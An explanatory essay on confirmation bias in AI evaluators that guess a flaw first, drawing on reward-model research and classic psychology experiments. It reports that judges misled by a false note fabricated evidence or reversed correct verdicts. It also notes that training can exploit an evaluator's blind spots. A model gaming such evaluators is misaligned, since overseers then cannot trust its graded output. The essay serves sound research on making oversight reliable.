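# Confirmation Bias in AI Evaluators That Guess the Flaw First

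## How an AI evaluator that guesses first works, and the two errors to look for

Confirmation bias is the tendency to search for, read or weigh evidence in a way that favours what one already suspects, or to stop looking once supporting evidence turns up. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s. It may also affect AI systems, which now grade much of the work that other AI systems produce. Some of these graders, called hypothesis-first evaluators, guess where an answer goes wrong and then reread it to check the guess. Working in this order might lead them to make two errors. They could see an expected flaw where there is none, or overlook a flaw they did not expect. Few experiments have directly tested whether this happens.

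### From one number to a guess and a second reading

A reward model scores or ranks answers, usually to train another model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes it as a learned function that predicts a score reflecting human preferences or some measure of quality on the task. The model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model wrongly gives low scores to one kind of answer, the model being trained learns to produce that kind less often.

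An AI judge is a language model used to grade another system's output. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic set-up in which the judge receives a piece of work and materials such as a marking scheme, then returns a score, a preference or a critique. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, filter training data and provide rewards, so one system may serve as both judge and reward model. An agentic judge can also use tools to run code, query a database or open files. In more flexible designs, it chooses each check based on the last one and decides when to stop.

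Early reward models for language models gave each answer a single number and no reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EnGRICH* that generative reward models write a critique of the competing answers before naming the better one, which gives people something to inspect and uses the underlying model's ability to reason. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to reason at length before scoring. The branch-and-rethink reward model in *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) went further by splitting the reasoning into two turns with a fixed order. In the first turn, the model picks out a few aspects of quality and lists suspected problems, and in the second it rereads the answers in light of that list.

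An evaluator that tries to consider everything may examine nothing closely, and guessing the flaw first is meant to prevent this. Jiao and colleagues call the problem judgment diffusion, in which a critique covers accuracy, relevance, completeness and clarity in turn, but none in enough depth to find a subtle bug. To measure it, they took 100 programming comparisons and had GPT-4o assign each sentence of the critiques to one aspect of quality. A model of Guo and colleagues' design devoted about 25% of its text to how well the code was implemented, while the guess-first model devoted over 75% to implementation and computational precision together. The comparison favors the guess-first model because its figure combines two aspects and the other covers one. The amount of text on a topic is also a poor guide to whether the evaluator found the bug. Still, the worry about shallow attention is reasonable,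 and it explains why designers would want a guess to direct the evaluator's attention.

### One answer, two readings

Suppose a user asks what it will cost to take 18 pupils to a museum and back by coach, with tickets at £25 each and the coach at £200 each way. The answer reads: "Tickets: 18 × 100 ÷ 4 = £450. Adding £200 for the coach gives £650."

It has one real flaw. The coach makes two journeys, so it costs £400 and the trip costs £850. It also multiplies by 100 and divides by 4 to multiply by 25, which is odd but correct.

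In its first turn, the evaluator chooses to focus on arithmetic and writes down that one line looks wrong because the ticket price of 25 is missing and an unexplained 100 and 4 appear. In its second turn, it returns to that line. If it works through the sum, it gets 450 and can drop the suspicion. It may then compare the coach fare with the question, or it may accept the whole answer, including the £650. If it mistakes the unexplained 100 for the error it expected, it reports a multiplication error that does not exist and may well never check the coach fare.

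In that last case, the evaluator's verdict that the answer is wrong happens to be correct, so it gets full marks if only the verdict is scored. Li and colleagues point out that this matters in training because a reward model that only has to choose between two answers can choose correctly based on an unreliable critique, and training then reinforces the critique along with the choice. The evaluator in the museum example would get no credit under the stricter standard used by Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026). *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested whether judges notice that an answer cites a document which a newer one has replaced, and counted a fault as caught only when the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

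### Counting false alarms and missed flaws

A false alarm is a flaw that the evaluator reports but the work does not have, and a missed flaw is one that the work has but the evaluator does not report. The evaluator can make both errors on the museum answer, so it helps to count flaw by flaw where the data allow it.

Many studies count whole answers instead. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's list of requirements, with excerpts from reviews as evidence. Some recommendations met every requirement and others broke exactly one. Restated as counts for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, their results for recommendations that came without any explanation look like this:

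| | Evaluator reports a flaw | Evaluator reports none | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw present (500) | 493 caught | 7 missed | Missed-flaw rate: 7 ÷ 500 = 1.4% |
| Flaw absent (500) | 195 false alarms | 305 rightly passed | False-alarm rate: 195 ÷ 500 = 39% |

Each rate comes from a single row of the table, but how far to trust a report also depends on how common flaws are. In the table, 195 of the 688 reports are false, or 28%. If only 50 of the 1,000 recommendations had a flaw, the same two rates would give about 370 false alarms and 49 correct reports, so 88% of the reports would be false.

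The literature uses "false negative" for two opposite errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) uses it for correct code that the reviewer rejects, which is a false alarm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in automatic verifiers, uses it the same way. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) uses it for real defects that a judge lets through, which are missed flaws. The meaning depends on whether a paper counts passing the work or finding a flaw as the positive result, and the meaning of "false positive" changes accordingly.

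Reward models are usually scored on preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model picks the answer that people preferred. Neither error rate can be calculated from this score. A false alarm about the worse answer even helps the score, because it pushes the model toward the preferred answer.

### More suspicious, or better at telling?

Suppose a change to an evaluator raises its catch rate from 84 flaws in 100 to 93. It may have become better at telling flawed work from sound work, or it may only have become readier to complain. Signal detection theory, a statistical framework that psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. In its simplest form each answer produces some strength of impression that something is wrong, and the evaluator reports a flaw whenever the impression passes a threshold. The distance between the typical impression from flawed work and the typical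 impression from sound work measures discrimination, written d′. The position of the threshold is the criterion, c, and a more negative c means a greater readiness to report. If H is the share of flaws caught, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Some invented figures show how two quite different changes can produce the same catch rate:

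| Evaluator | Caught, per 100 flawed | False alarms, per 100 sound | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| More suspicious | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Better at telling | 93 | 7 | 3.0 | 0 |

The more suspicious evaluator finds nine more flaws but also raises fifteen more false alarms. This is a criterion shift, because its ability to distinguish good work from bad hasn't changed.

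Chen and colleagues observed a similar effect when they attached to each recommendation a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked it. The false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, while the judges still caught nearly every flaw. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59, and discrimination (d′) rose from 2.42 to 2.66. Most of the change came from three open-weight models; two Claude Opus models changed much less. The rise in d′ is less certain than the shift in the criterion because there were almost no misses, so z(H) depends on a handful of cases and on the statistical correction for rates near 100%. The judges' instructions mentioned only that the assistant was sometimes wrong, without suggesting a particular flaw.

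A criterion shift harms training even when discrimination holds steady. *Checking the Checkers* covers a common method that compares several answers to the same question and rewards each with a yes or a no. The useful part of that reward is proportional to 1 minus the false-alarm rate minus the missed-flaw rate. With the restaurant figures, that quantity drops from about 0.60 to 0.40.

A higher catch rate proves little about a hypothesis-first evaluator without the false-alarm rate. An evaluator that has only become stricter will report more flaws of every kind, while one with confirmation bias should report the flaw it guessed more often, whether or not it is present, and other flaws less often. To tell the two apart, an experiment must record which flaw the evaluator guessed.

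### Where bias can enter

Bias can enter the museum example at four points. It can affect where the evaluator looks. If the evaluator has guessed an arithmetic error, it may check the ticket line and never compare the coach fare with the question. (This form is the best known in people, from Peter Wason's 1960 experiment on guessing a number rule.) Bias can also affect how the evaluator interprets what it finds, so that it mistakes an unexplained 100 for a slip when it is a shortcut. It can affect how much weight the evaluator gives each piece of evidence. The evaluator may work out that 18 × 100 ÷ 4 is 450, write that down, and still base its verdict on the odd presentation. Bias can also affect when the evaluator stops searching, if it stops after finding one apparent error in the first line.

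These four are hard to tell apart from a verdict alone, but a record of the judge's steps gives researchers more evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave agentic judges a false note about the work they were to grade, then compared their records with and without the note. They sorted the verdicts that the note had spoiled into three groups. In the first, the judge searched less and stopped at the first sign that agreed with the note. In the second, it fabricated evidence or a requirement nobody had set. In the third, it investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion, and then reversed it. The first group matches stopping fairly well, the third matches weighing fairly well, and the second matches reading more loosely. There is no separate group for a judge that searches just as long but in the wrong place. An instruction to look harder might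 help a judge that stops too soon, but it would do little for one that has already found the right answer and rejected it.

A system can also miss a flaw that its judge detected. Zhang and colleagues studied the judge attached to an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 114 of its notes, the judge described a defect in the order-confirmation step or the shopping cart. It recorded 113 of these under "brand voice" because its scoring scheme had only three categories and none of them fitted. The check that could block a release did not use the scores at all. Anyone who looked only at the final output would have wrongly concluded that the judge had missed the defects.

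### A guess of its own, or one handed to it

Brown and colleagues told the judge in a note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found that it left some requirements unmet (or, where the judge had failed the work without the note, that it met them all). They supplied the suspicion, whereas the evaluator in the museum example formed its own. Most experiments on AI judges also supply the suspicion, since this lets researchers control its content, but their results don't necessarily show what happens when an evaluator forms its own.

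Two differences suggest that experiments with supplied suspicions overstate the problem for an evaluator that forms its own guess, while a third suggests they understate it. First, Brown and colleagues measured harm in cases where the judge had been right without the note and the note contradicted it, so the suspicion was always false. An evaluator that guesses after reading the answer will often be right, and some lean towards such a guess is sensible. Second, a note from an expert carries authority that the evaluator's own guess lacks, so a judge that gives way to the note may be showing deference more than confirmation bias. Third, when the strange multiplication prompts the guess and then serves as evidence for it on the second reading, the evaluator counts one observation twice, whereas an outsider who had really checked the sum would have added new evidence.

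To test how a suspicion supplied by someone else affects the museum evaluator, a researcher would add a line saying that a mathematics teacher had found a mistake in the ticket sum. To test the effect of the evaluator's own suspicion, the researcher would let it write down its guess, then compare its reports, flaw by flaw, with its reports when it reads the same answer twice without guessing first.

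## Theory: when testing a guess by looking for support misleads

An evaluator that suspects the ticket sum is wrong will check it, and that isn't biased. Psychologists have worked out when checking what one already suspects leads to wrong conclusions and when it is the best approach. Their analysis also explains why false alarms and missed flaws need separate remedies.

### What a check can uncover

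A positive test checks a case where the thing should be found if the guess is right. Klayman and Ha (1987) introduced the idea in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* to clear up a confusion. Earlier writers had urged people to seek disconfirmation, which could mean checking cases where the thing should be absent if the guess is right, or checking the cases most likely to prove the guess wrong. Wason designed his number-rule experiment, the 2-4-6 task, so that the two were equivalent, but in other situations they often differ.

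Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product, when in fact any visual advertising would work. Because the belief is narrower than the truth, every commercial succeeds, and a manufacturer who runs nothing else never learns that magazine advertisements would have worked too.

Now suppose that only prime-time television works, so the manufacturer's belief is too broad. A daytime commercial would fail and refute the belief. Radio advertisements would also fail, but the manufacturer already expects that, so trying them would not reveal the error.

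If the secret is humor, the belief and the truth partly overlap. Either a serious commercial that fails or a funny radio advertisement that succeeds would refute the belief, but only the radio advertisement would reveal a method the manufacturer had overlooked.

The same analysis applies to an evaluator if we replace television commercials with the steps it suspects, and effective advertising with the steps that really contain errors. The table below varies the museum answer to illustrate each case, including the two remaining ones, in which the guess and the truth match exactly or do not overlap.

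| Guess compared with truth | Steps suspected | Steps really wrong | Result of checking the suspected steps | Flaw left unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | Ticket sum | Ticket sum, coach fare | Error found, guess supported | Coach fare |
| Wider | Ticket sum, coach fare, final addition | Coach fare | Two suspicions refuted, one supported | None |
| Partly overlapping | Ticket sum, final addition | Ticket sum, coach fare | One suspicion refuted, one supported | Coach fare |
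| No overlap | Ticket sum | Coach fare | Suspicion refuted | Coach fare |
| Exact match | Coach fare | Coach fare | Error found, guess supported | None |

The original museum answer is an example of the case with no overlap. Klayman and Ha thought this case was unlikely in Wason's task because the experimenter first gives people an example that fits the rule. An evaluator isn't given a genuine flaw to start from, so its guess can be entirely wrong.

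Checking a suspected step can refute the suspicion, but it cannot reveal a flaw elsewhere. The two errors therefore have largely different causes. The evaluator raises a false alarm about the ticket sum because it mishandles evidence it has already looked at, whereas it most likely misses the coach fare because it never looks there. Reading the ticket line fairly would prevent the false alarm, but the evaluator would still miss the other flaw.

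One-sided checking doesn't necessarily lead to overconfidence either. In *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, McKenzie defines confirmation bias as testing or evaluating a guess in a way that systematically produces too much confidence in it. By that definition, a person can check only what the guess suggests and still be unbiased, as long as they allow for what they left unchecked when they draw a conclusion. For example, an evaluator that checks only the ticket sum can reasonably conclude that the sum is right, but not that the whole answer is.

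The same blind spot can affect the people who supervise an evaluator. Klayman and Ha describe a university admissions panel that can follow the students it accepted but not those it rejected. The panel never learns which rejections were mistakes, so its criteria may grow too strict. Likewise, a developer who audits only the flaws an evaluator reports will find false alarms but no missed flaws. To find those, the developer has to start from answers with known errors and check whether the evaluator's guesses include those errors.

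### Weighing an odd line

How far should an odd-looking line raise the suspicion of an error? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, set it out in the form that is easiest to use here:

odds of a flaw after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is a flaw ÷ chance of the evidence if there is none)

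The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally common in flawed and sound work has a ratio of 1, so it should not change the evaluator's belief that the work is flawed, however suspicious it looks.

Suppose that 20% of answers to questions like the museum one contain a multiplication error. An oddly written line appears in 90% of the answers with the error and 60% of those without it, since many correct answers use shortcuts. Before reading an answer, the odds of an error are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so finding an odd line raises the odds to 0.375, a probability of about 0.27. Of 1,000 answers, 180 have an odd line and the error, and 480 have an odd line without the error, so about 27% of the 660 answers with an odd line have the error.

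So the odd line is only a weak reason to look again. If a hypothesis-first evaluator returns to it and counts the same 100 and 4 as fresh support, it multiplies the odds of an error by 1.5 a second time, which raises the probability to 0.36. Two more passes would raise it to 0.56, and the evaluator would think an error more likely than not, though it had learned nothing since its first look.

A second reading is worth doing when it adds new evidence. Suppose the evaluator works out the sum and finds the line's result wrong in 95% of lines with an error and, through its own slips, in 2% of lines without one. Starting from a probability of 0.27 that the line has an error, finding the result wrong would raise the probability to about 0.95, and finding it correct would lower it to about 0.02. (This assumes that the odd notation doesn't itself make the evaluator more likely to slip.) The evaluator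 works in the same order as in the double-counting case, but here it does the sum.

The 60%, the share of sound answers that also look odd, is the easiest number to leave out of this calculation. Doherty and colleagues call the tendency to leave out such figures pseudodiagnosticity. They describe an earlier experiment by Kern and Doherty in which 65 advanced medical students had to decide which of two equally common diseases a patient had. The patient had a fever and a rash, and the students knew that 84% of people with disease A get the rash. They could uncover one more percentage. Only the share of people with disease B who get the rash would have helped, because the likelihood ratio can't be calculated without it. Each student did two such problems, and just 11 of the 65 picked the useful figure both times.

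Perhaps people skip the second percentage because they assume the two must add up to 100%. Doherty and colleagues tested this by prominently telling 155 students that the figures could sum to anything. The students chose better than those in most of the researchers' earlier studies, but many still picked the useless figure. In the museum example, an evaluator that knew the 90% figure and assumed the other was 10% would put the probability of an error at 0.69 instead of 0.27.

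People do much better when they can see both percentages, or when someone names the alternative. For the museum answer, the alternative to "this is a multiplication error" is "this is a correct shortcut", and an evaluator that writes down only the error has nothing to compare it with. High initial suspicion may worsen this neglect of the alternative. Ofir (1988), in *Pseudodiagnosticity in judgment under uncertainty*, found that people considered how often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is false if the hypothesis was initially improbable, but ignored this if the hypothesis was already probable and the evidence fitted it.

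Some biases appear only when a certain way of choosing checks is combined with a certain way of interpreting the results. McKenzie, drawing on earlier work by Klayman, describes three such combinations. In one, people run positive tests, asking questions to which their guess predicts a yes, and those they ask tend to say yes anyway, so the answers seem to support the guess more than they should. An evaluator that asks itself "is there an error in this line?" and tends to agree would also overestimate the support for its guess. In another, people give more weight to a feature that is present than to one that is absent, and in a positive test the present feature is the one that supports the guess.

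The third combination is subtler. On an imaginary planet, Gloms and Fizos are equally common, and 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wear hula hoops. Someone who suspects a creature is a Glom asks whether it wears one. A no should raise the probability of a Glom from 0.50 to 0.64, and a yes should lower it to 0.17. People given comparable figures answered 0.62 and 0.27, so they underreacted more to the answer that counted against their guess. A no comes 70% of the time, so the correct probabilities average 0.50, while theirs average about 0.52. This small drift toward the guess occurs even though the question is sensible and the answers are truthful.

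Double counting, ignoring the alternative and giving too little weight to contrary evidence are different mistakes, though all can cause overconfidence. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom (1983), in *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective*, used Bayes' rule to sort out the research on such mistakes. They concluded that psychologists had used "confirmation bias" to describe several distinct phenomena, and that some of the supposed biases might not be biases. An instruction to consider other explanations might stop an evaluator from ignoring the alternative but not from counting the same oddity twice.

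### How many flaws the guesses must cover

Missed flaws depend on how often the guesses land in the right place. A simple model makes the trade-off visible. Let c be the share of real flaws that the guesses cover, d1 the chance of catching a covered flaw and d0 the chance of catching one that the guesses leave out. Then the share of all flaws caught, known as recall, is

recall = c·d1 + (1 − c)·d0

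In a hypothetical example, a focused second reading catches 90% of the flaws it is aimed at and 20% of the rest, while a broad reading with no guess catches 50% of all flaws. If the guesses cover a fraction c of the flaws, guessing first gives a recall of 0.2 + 0.7c, which beats the broad reading only if c exceeds about 0.43. Recall is 0.69 when the guesses cover 70% of flaws, but 0.41 when they cover 30%, which is worse than not guessing.

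The break-even point is (b − d0) ÷ (d1 − d0), where b is the recall of the broad reading. It depends heavily on how well the evaluator detects flaws outside the guess. If the evaluator gives some attention to the rest of the answer, so that d0 is 0.4, guesses that cover just over 20% of flaws are enough. If it ignores the rest completely, they must cover more than 55%. Making more guesses raises c but divides the evaluator's attention, which may lower d1 and bring back the judgment diffusion that guessing was meant to fix.

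The formula also leaves out false alarms. An evaluator that reported an error in every suspected line would have a perfect d1 of 1.

The value of c may also fall during training, even if the evaluator stays the same. Suppose a model's answers contain 100 flaws and the evaluator's guesses cover 70 of them. The evaluator catches 63 of those 70 and 6 of the other 30. Training penalizes the flaws the evaluator catches, so suppose it removes 60 of the covered flaws and none of the uncovered ones. The guesses now cover only 10 of the 40 remaining flaws, so c has dropped from 0.70 to 0.25 and recall from 0.69 to about 0.38. The answers have improved, but the evaluator now does worse than the broad reading on the flaws that are left, and someone relying on its original test score would not know. The risk is greatest when the guesses never change, such as when an evaluator works from a fixed list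 of criteria. Guesses that adapt to each answer might cover more of the remaining flaws.

### The case for checking where the guess points

Klayman and Ha did not regard positive testing as a vice. They argued that it is often the fastest way to discover that a guess is wrong. Let t be the share of steps that contain flaws and h the share that the evaluator suspects. The chance that a suspected step turns out sound is

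1 − t/h + m·(1 − h)/h

where m is the chance that an unsuspected step turns out flawed. If the evaluator suspects about as many steps as are really flawed, so that h = t, this reduces to m·(1 − t)/t. Whenever flaws affect fewer than half of the steps, a suspected step is more likely than an unsuspected one to show that the guess is wrong.

Suppose that a long answer has 100 steps, 10 of them flawed, and that the evaluator suspects 10 steps and is right about 4. Checking a suspected step reveals a mistake in the guess 60% of the time. Checking one of the other 90 does so less than 7% of the time, because only 6 of them are flawed. The evaluator also finds flaws faster by checking suspected steps, at 40% of checks against 7%. If it has time for only 10 checks, it should check the steps it suspects. It will still miss 6 of the 10 flaws, so it should check the other steps too if it has time.

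The choice of test also depends on which error is worse. Klayman and Ha contrast an employer, who may worry more about hiring an incompetent applicant than about passing over a good one, with a doctor facing a serious infectious disease, who must not miss a case. The doctor should therefore test people who seem healthy. By the same reasoning, an evaluator that screens for rare but dangerous flaws has more reason to check what it does not suspect.

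The argument fails when the truth is broader than the guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt Wason's task for language models. They acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point and explain that they kept Wason's approach because their hidden rules are generally broad.

Klayman and Ha considered one guess at a time. Navarro and Perfors's *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy* (2011) extended the defense to a learner who has many possible rules but can keep only a few in mind. The learner proposes cases, and an "oracle" truthfully says whether each one fits the hidden rule. The ideal case to propose is one that fits half of the remaining rules, since either answer then eliminates half of them. But most rules that people consider are sparse, meaning that each is true of only a minority of cases. A case picked at random will usually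 fit far fewer than half of the rules, so the oracle will nearly always say no.

Suppose there are 100 possible rules, each true of a tenth of all cases. A random case fits about 10 of them, so a yes-or-no reply about whether it fits the correct rule carries about 0.47 bits of information, out of a maximum of 1. If the learner has five rules in mind and picks a case that fits all five, that case should fit 14 or 15 of the 100, and the reply carries about 0.60 bits. For a case that fits none of the five, the reply carries about 0.45 bits. The positive test is more informative because it moves the odds of a yes closer to even, and it gives information about rules the learner hasn't thought of yet.

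Navarro and Perfors also explain why rules tend to be sparse. A good category groups things that resemble one another more than they resemble everything else. Members of a small group can be very alike or very unlike, while similarity within large groups tends toward the average, so the best categories are mostly small. They confirmed this with people's similarity ratings for numbers, countries and family relationships. For 15 kinship terms, they scored all 32,768 possible groupings and found that as they raised the standard for a good category, the categories that met it got smaller. Flaws seem sparse too, since an error such as "charges for one coach journey instead of two" is absent from nearly all answers.

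The advantage of positive tests depends on the learner's limited memory. A learner who can consider every remaining rule at once does best with tests that split the rules in half, and positive tests then have no special advantage. A language model that can write out a long list of possible flaws needs positive tests less than a person does. Navarro and Perfors also assume that the rules a learner has in mind are a roughly random sample of the plausible ones, but an evaluator's guesses may cluster around the flaws that are easiest to notice.

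Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) go further in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* and explicitly defend the bias. They model someone choosing between newspapers with different slants to decide which of two claims is true. The model uses quantum probability, mathematics in which the order of two observations can affect the final belief, but it doesn't require quantum processes in the brain. In the model, an undecided reader minimizes the chance of a wrong decision by choosing a neutral newspaper. As the reader becomes more confident, the best choice moves closer to the reader's own view. If the reader makes the best choice at every step, the chance of error falls exponentially, and the reader needs to remember only the latest result.

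This result gives only limited support to a hypothesis-first evaluator. The reader in the model updates correctly on whatever the newspaper reports, so the result supports a slanted choice of where to look, but not misreading what is there. Brody and colleagues compare their reader with one who has only a single weak source, which reports yes 47% of the time under one claim and 58% under the other, so much of the gain may come from having a choice at all. The best choice can also depend on the goal. When they restricted the reader to two particular newspapers, one gave the lower chance of error and the other gave more information.

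They also assume that sources are noisy but not deceptive, and warn that confirmation bias can be exploited when that assumption is false. Training a model against an evaluator can undermine the assumption even if the model doesn't intend to deceive, because training rewards whatever the evaluator accepts, including errors that look sound.

The defenses share the more basic assumption that the result of a check does not lean towards the guess. Navarro and Perfors allow the oracle to make occasional mistakes, and Klayman and Ha show that their advice still holds when feedback is imperfect, but the mistakes in both cases do not favor what the tester already believes. Klayman and Ha leave the interpretation of results to other research. When an evaluator rereads an answer, the model that guessed the flaw also judges whether the text supports the guess. An agentic judge that runs the sum as code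 comes closer to having an independent oracle, at least for flaws that code can test.

We cannot tell from theory how far a real evaluator departs from these assumptions, because the formulas fit good and bad evaluators equally well. If an evaluator's guesses cover 80% of flaws and it works out the sums on its second reading, its recall under the illustrative figures is 0.76, compared with 0.50 for the broad reading, and its checks will clear most false suspicions. If its guesses cover 30% and the second reading only revisits the same oddities, it will miss more flaws and raise more false alarms than an evaluator that never guessed.

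## Laboratory experiments on how people test their guesses

Psychologists have measured how far people's testing departs from the ideal. In some experiments people formed their own suspicion, as a hypothesis-first evaluator does, and in others the researchers gave them one. Some of the experiments are relevant to false alarms and others to missed flaws.

### Guessing a number rule

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time. He told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, which the student had to discover. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The student wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each, and Wason said whether each set fitted. He asked students to announce the rule only when highly confident. He told them if they were wrong, and they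 carried on for up to 45 minutes.

Nearly every rule that 2 4 6 brings to mind is narrower than the true rule. One student tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5, was told yes each time, and announced that each number was two more than the last. To expose the mistake, she needed a set that broke her guess and still got a yes, such as 2 6 8. A set that got a no, such as 6 4 2, would not have exposed it, because 6 4 2 breaks both her guess and the true rule.

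Six students announced the right rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Jhaveri and colleagues note in their summary of the experiment that 21 of the 29 had found the right rule by the end. The students who were right on their first try had tested an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, compared with fewer than four for those who were wrong.

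Wason also counted how many of the sets each student wrote down conflicted with the student's stated reasons and how many agreed. The ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets averaged 1.79 for the students who were right the first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong.

Students also tended to keep their first ideas. Of the 22 students who got the rule wrong, 18 announced a rule that was at least partly the reason they had given for their first set. After Wason told students that a rule was wrong, more than half of the next sets they tried still fitted it. Three students later announced the rejected rule again in different words.

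A high ratio partly reflects how many ideas a student had, because a student who drops one idea for another will write sets that conflict with the old reason without trying to refute anything. Wason also did not assign students to test in a particular way, so those who were more patient or more inventive may have both varied their sets and found the rule.

The wrong announcements have other possible explanations. Students used to number-series puzzles may have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6. They may also have announced a rule to find out from the experimenter whether it was right. Wason thought this unlikely because testing a rule by elimination isn't hard, but a wrong announcement had little consequence for the student. Klayman and Ha later pointed out that positive testing works poorly in this task because the true rule is broader than the guess.

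The experiment shows how much a person's own guess can govern their search for evidence. Wason's answers were always true and left nothing to interpret, so the students' errors came from the sets they chose and from how early they stopped. The result is therefore relevant to missed flaws, but much less relevant to false alarms. It also suggests how much people rely on outside correction, which an evaluator grading a new answer does not get. Of the 13 students who announced just one wrong rule, ten announced the right one at their next attempt, after Wason had told them they were wrong.

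### Questions that assume the answer

Unlike Wason's students, who could not affect the feedback they received, an interviewer can affect the answers. Mark Snyder and William Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, asked some students to find out whether a person was an extravert and others whether the person was an introvert. Each student picked 12 questions from a list of 26. Students testing for extraversion tended to pick questions that suit a known extravert, such as what the person would do to liven up a party, while those testing for introversion tended to pick questions such as what makes it hard to open up to people.

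In a further experiment, students actually conducted the interviews, and other people listened to the answers without hearing the questions. The listeners rated interviewees as more outgoing when the interviewer had been testing for extraversion. The interviewers had, in effect, produced evidence for the hypothesis Snyder and Swann had given them.

The list of questions may explain much of this. Almost anyone can say how they would liven up a party, so the answer reveals little about whether they are an extravert, and the list gave students few better options. In *Confirmatory and Diagnosing Strategies in Social Information Gathering* (1982), Yaacov Trope and Miriam Bassok offered people questions that differed in how well the answers would separate the two types of person. People chose mainly on that basis, and much less by whether a question matched the hypothesis. In *The Questions Lay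 Interviewers Ask* (Trope, Bassok and Alon, 1984), people wrote their own questions and rarely wrote leading ones.

So people don't generally prefer useless questions, but they use them when given them, and the questions then distort the results. The developer who writes an AI evaluator's instructions for the second reading chooses its questions, as Snyder and Swann did for their participants. "What is the mistake in this line?" assumes that there is one, while "What does this line come to?" does not. The text of an answer can't change to please the evaluator, as an interviewee's replies might, but the evaluator may still invent the mistake that the question assumes.

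### Reading mixed evidence

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) studied how people judge evidence they are given. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* they recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The researchers swapped which method produced which result for some students, so the method's quality could not explain the students' ratings of the studies.

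Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. They found flaws in a method when its result contradicted their view but tended to accept the same method when its result supported it. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed.

The first of these findings has held up better than the second. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) again found that people rated evidence more highly when it supported their views. But attitudes moved apart only in people's own reports of how they had changed, not in comparisons of attitudes measured before and after. For *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, including one on capital punishment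 modeled on the 1979 study. They randomly assigned people to different evidence and found no sign that contrary evidence pushed people further toward their original views.

Doubting a surprising study can be reasonable. Someone with good grounds for believing that the death penalty deters murder has some reason to suspect an error in a study that finds otherwise. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted this, but objected that people then used the evidence they had discounted to strengthen the belief that had made them discount it. An evaluator would make the same mistake if it dismissed a correct sum because it suspected the line, and then became more suspicious because it had found nothing to show that the line was right.

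Opinions about capital punishment are often years old and tied to a person's politics, unlike a guess about a ticket sum. Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, tested a more ordinary kind of expectation. They showed computer science students a plot that supposedly came from a study of personal wealth. The overall trend went down, but the trend within each age group went up, so the plot could support two readings. Among students who came with one expectation, 42 of 119 (35%) gave the reading that fit it, compared with 7 of 52 (13%) of the other students. The expectations were the students' own, which is rare in this literature, but this also means the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much statistics they knew.

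The research organization MITRE used a more complex task, meant to resemble the work of investigators and intelligence analysts. Participants gave more weight to new evidence when it supported what they believed at the time, but their beliefs did not affect whether they classed it as confirming or disconfirming. They recognized contrary evidence and still gave it too little weight. This is the weighing error from the museum example, in which the evaluator works out the sum correctly but reports a mistake anyway.

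### Naming a suspect halfway through

Barbara O'Brien's *Prime Suspect* (2009) compared people who stated a guess early with people who did not, which none of the experiments above did. Her participants read a mock police file. She asked some to name a suspect partway through, while the others read to the end first.

Overcoming Bias' *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a blog post about a paper on the experiments by O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth, explains that the first half of the file pointed to one obvious suspect, whom almost everyone named. The second half introduced a stronger suspect, but people who had named the first still tended to suspect him. Compared with participants who had not committed themselves, they found the evidence against him more incriminating and preferred further lines of inquiry that concerned him. They were therefore prone to both errors at once, since holding on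 to the first suspect also meant passing over the second.

The participants who read straight through saw the same first half, and many of them presumably suspected the same man. The difference between the groups therefore comes from stating the guess, beyond any harm an unspoken guess does. A hypothesis-first evaluator also states its guess.

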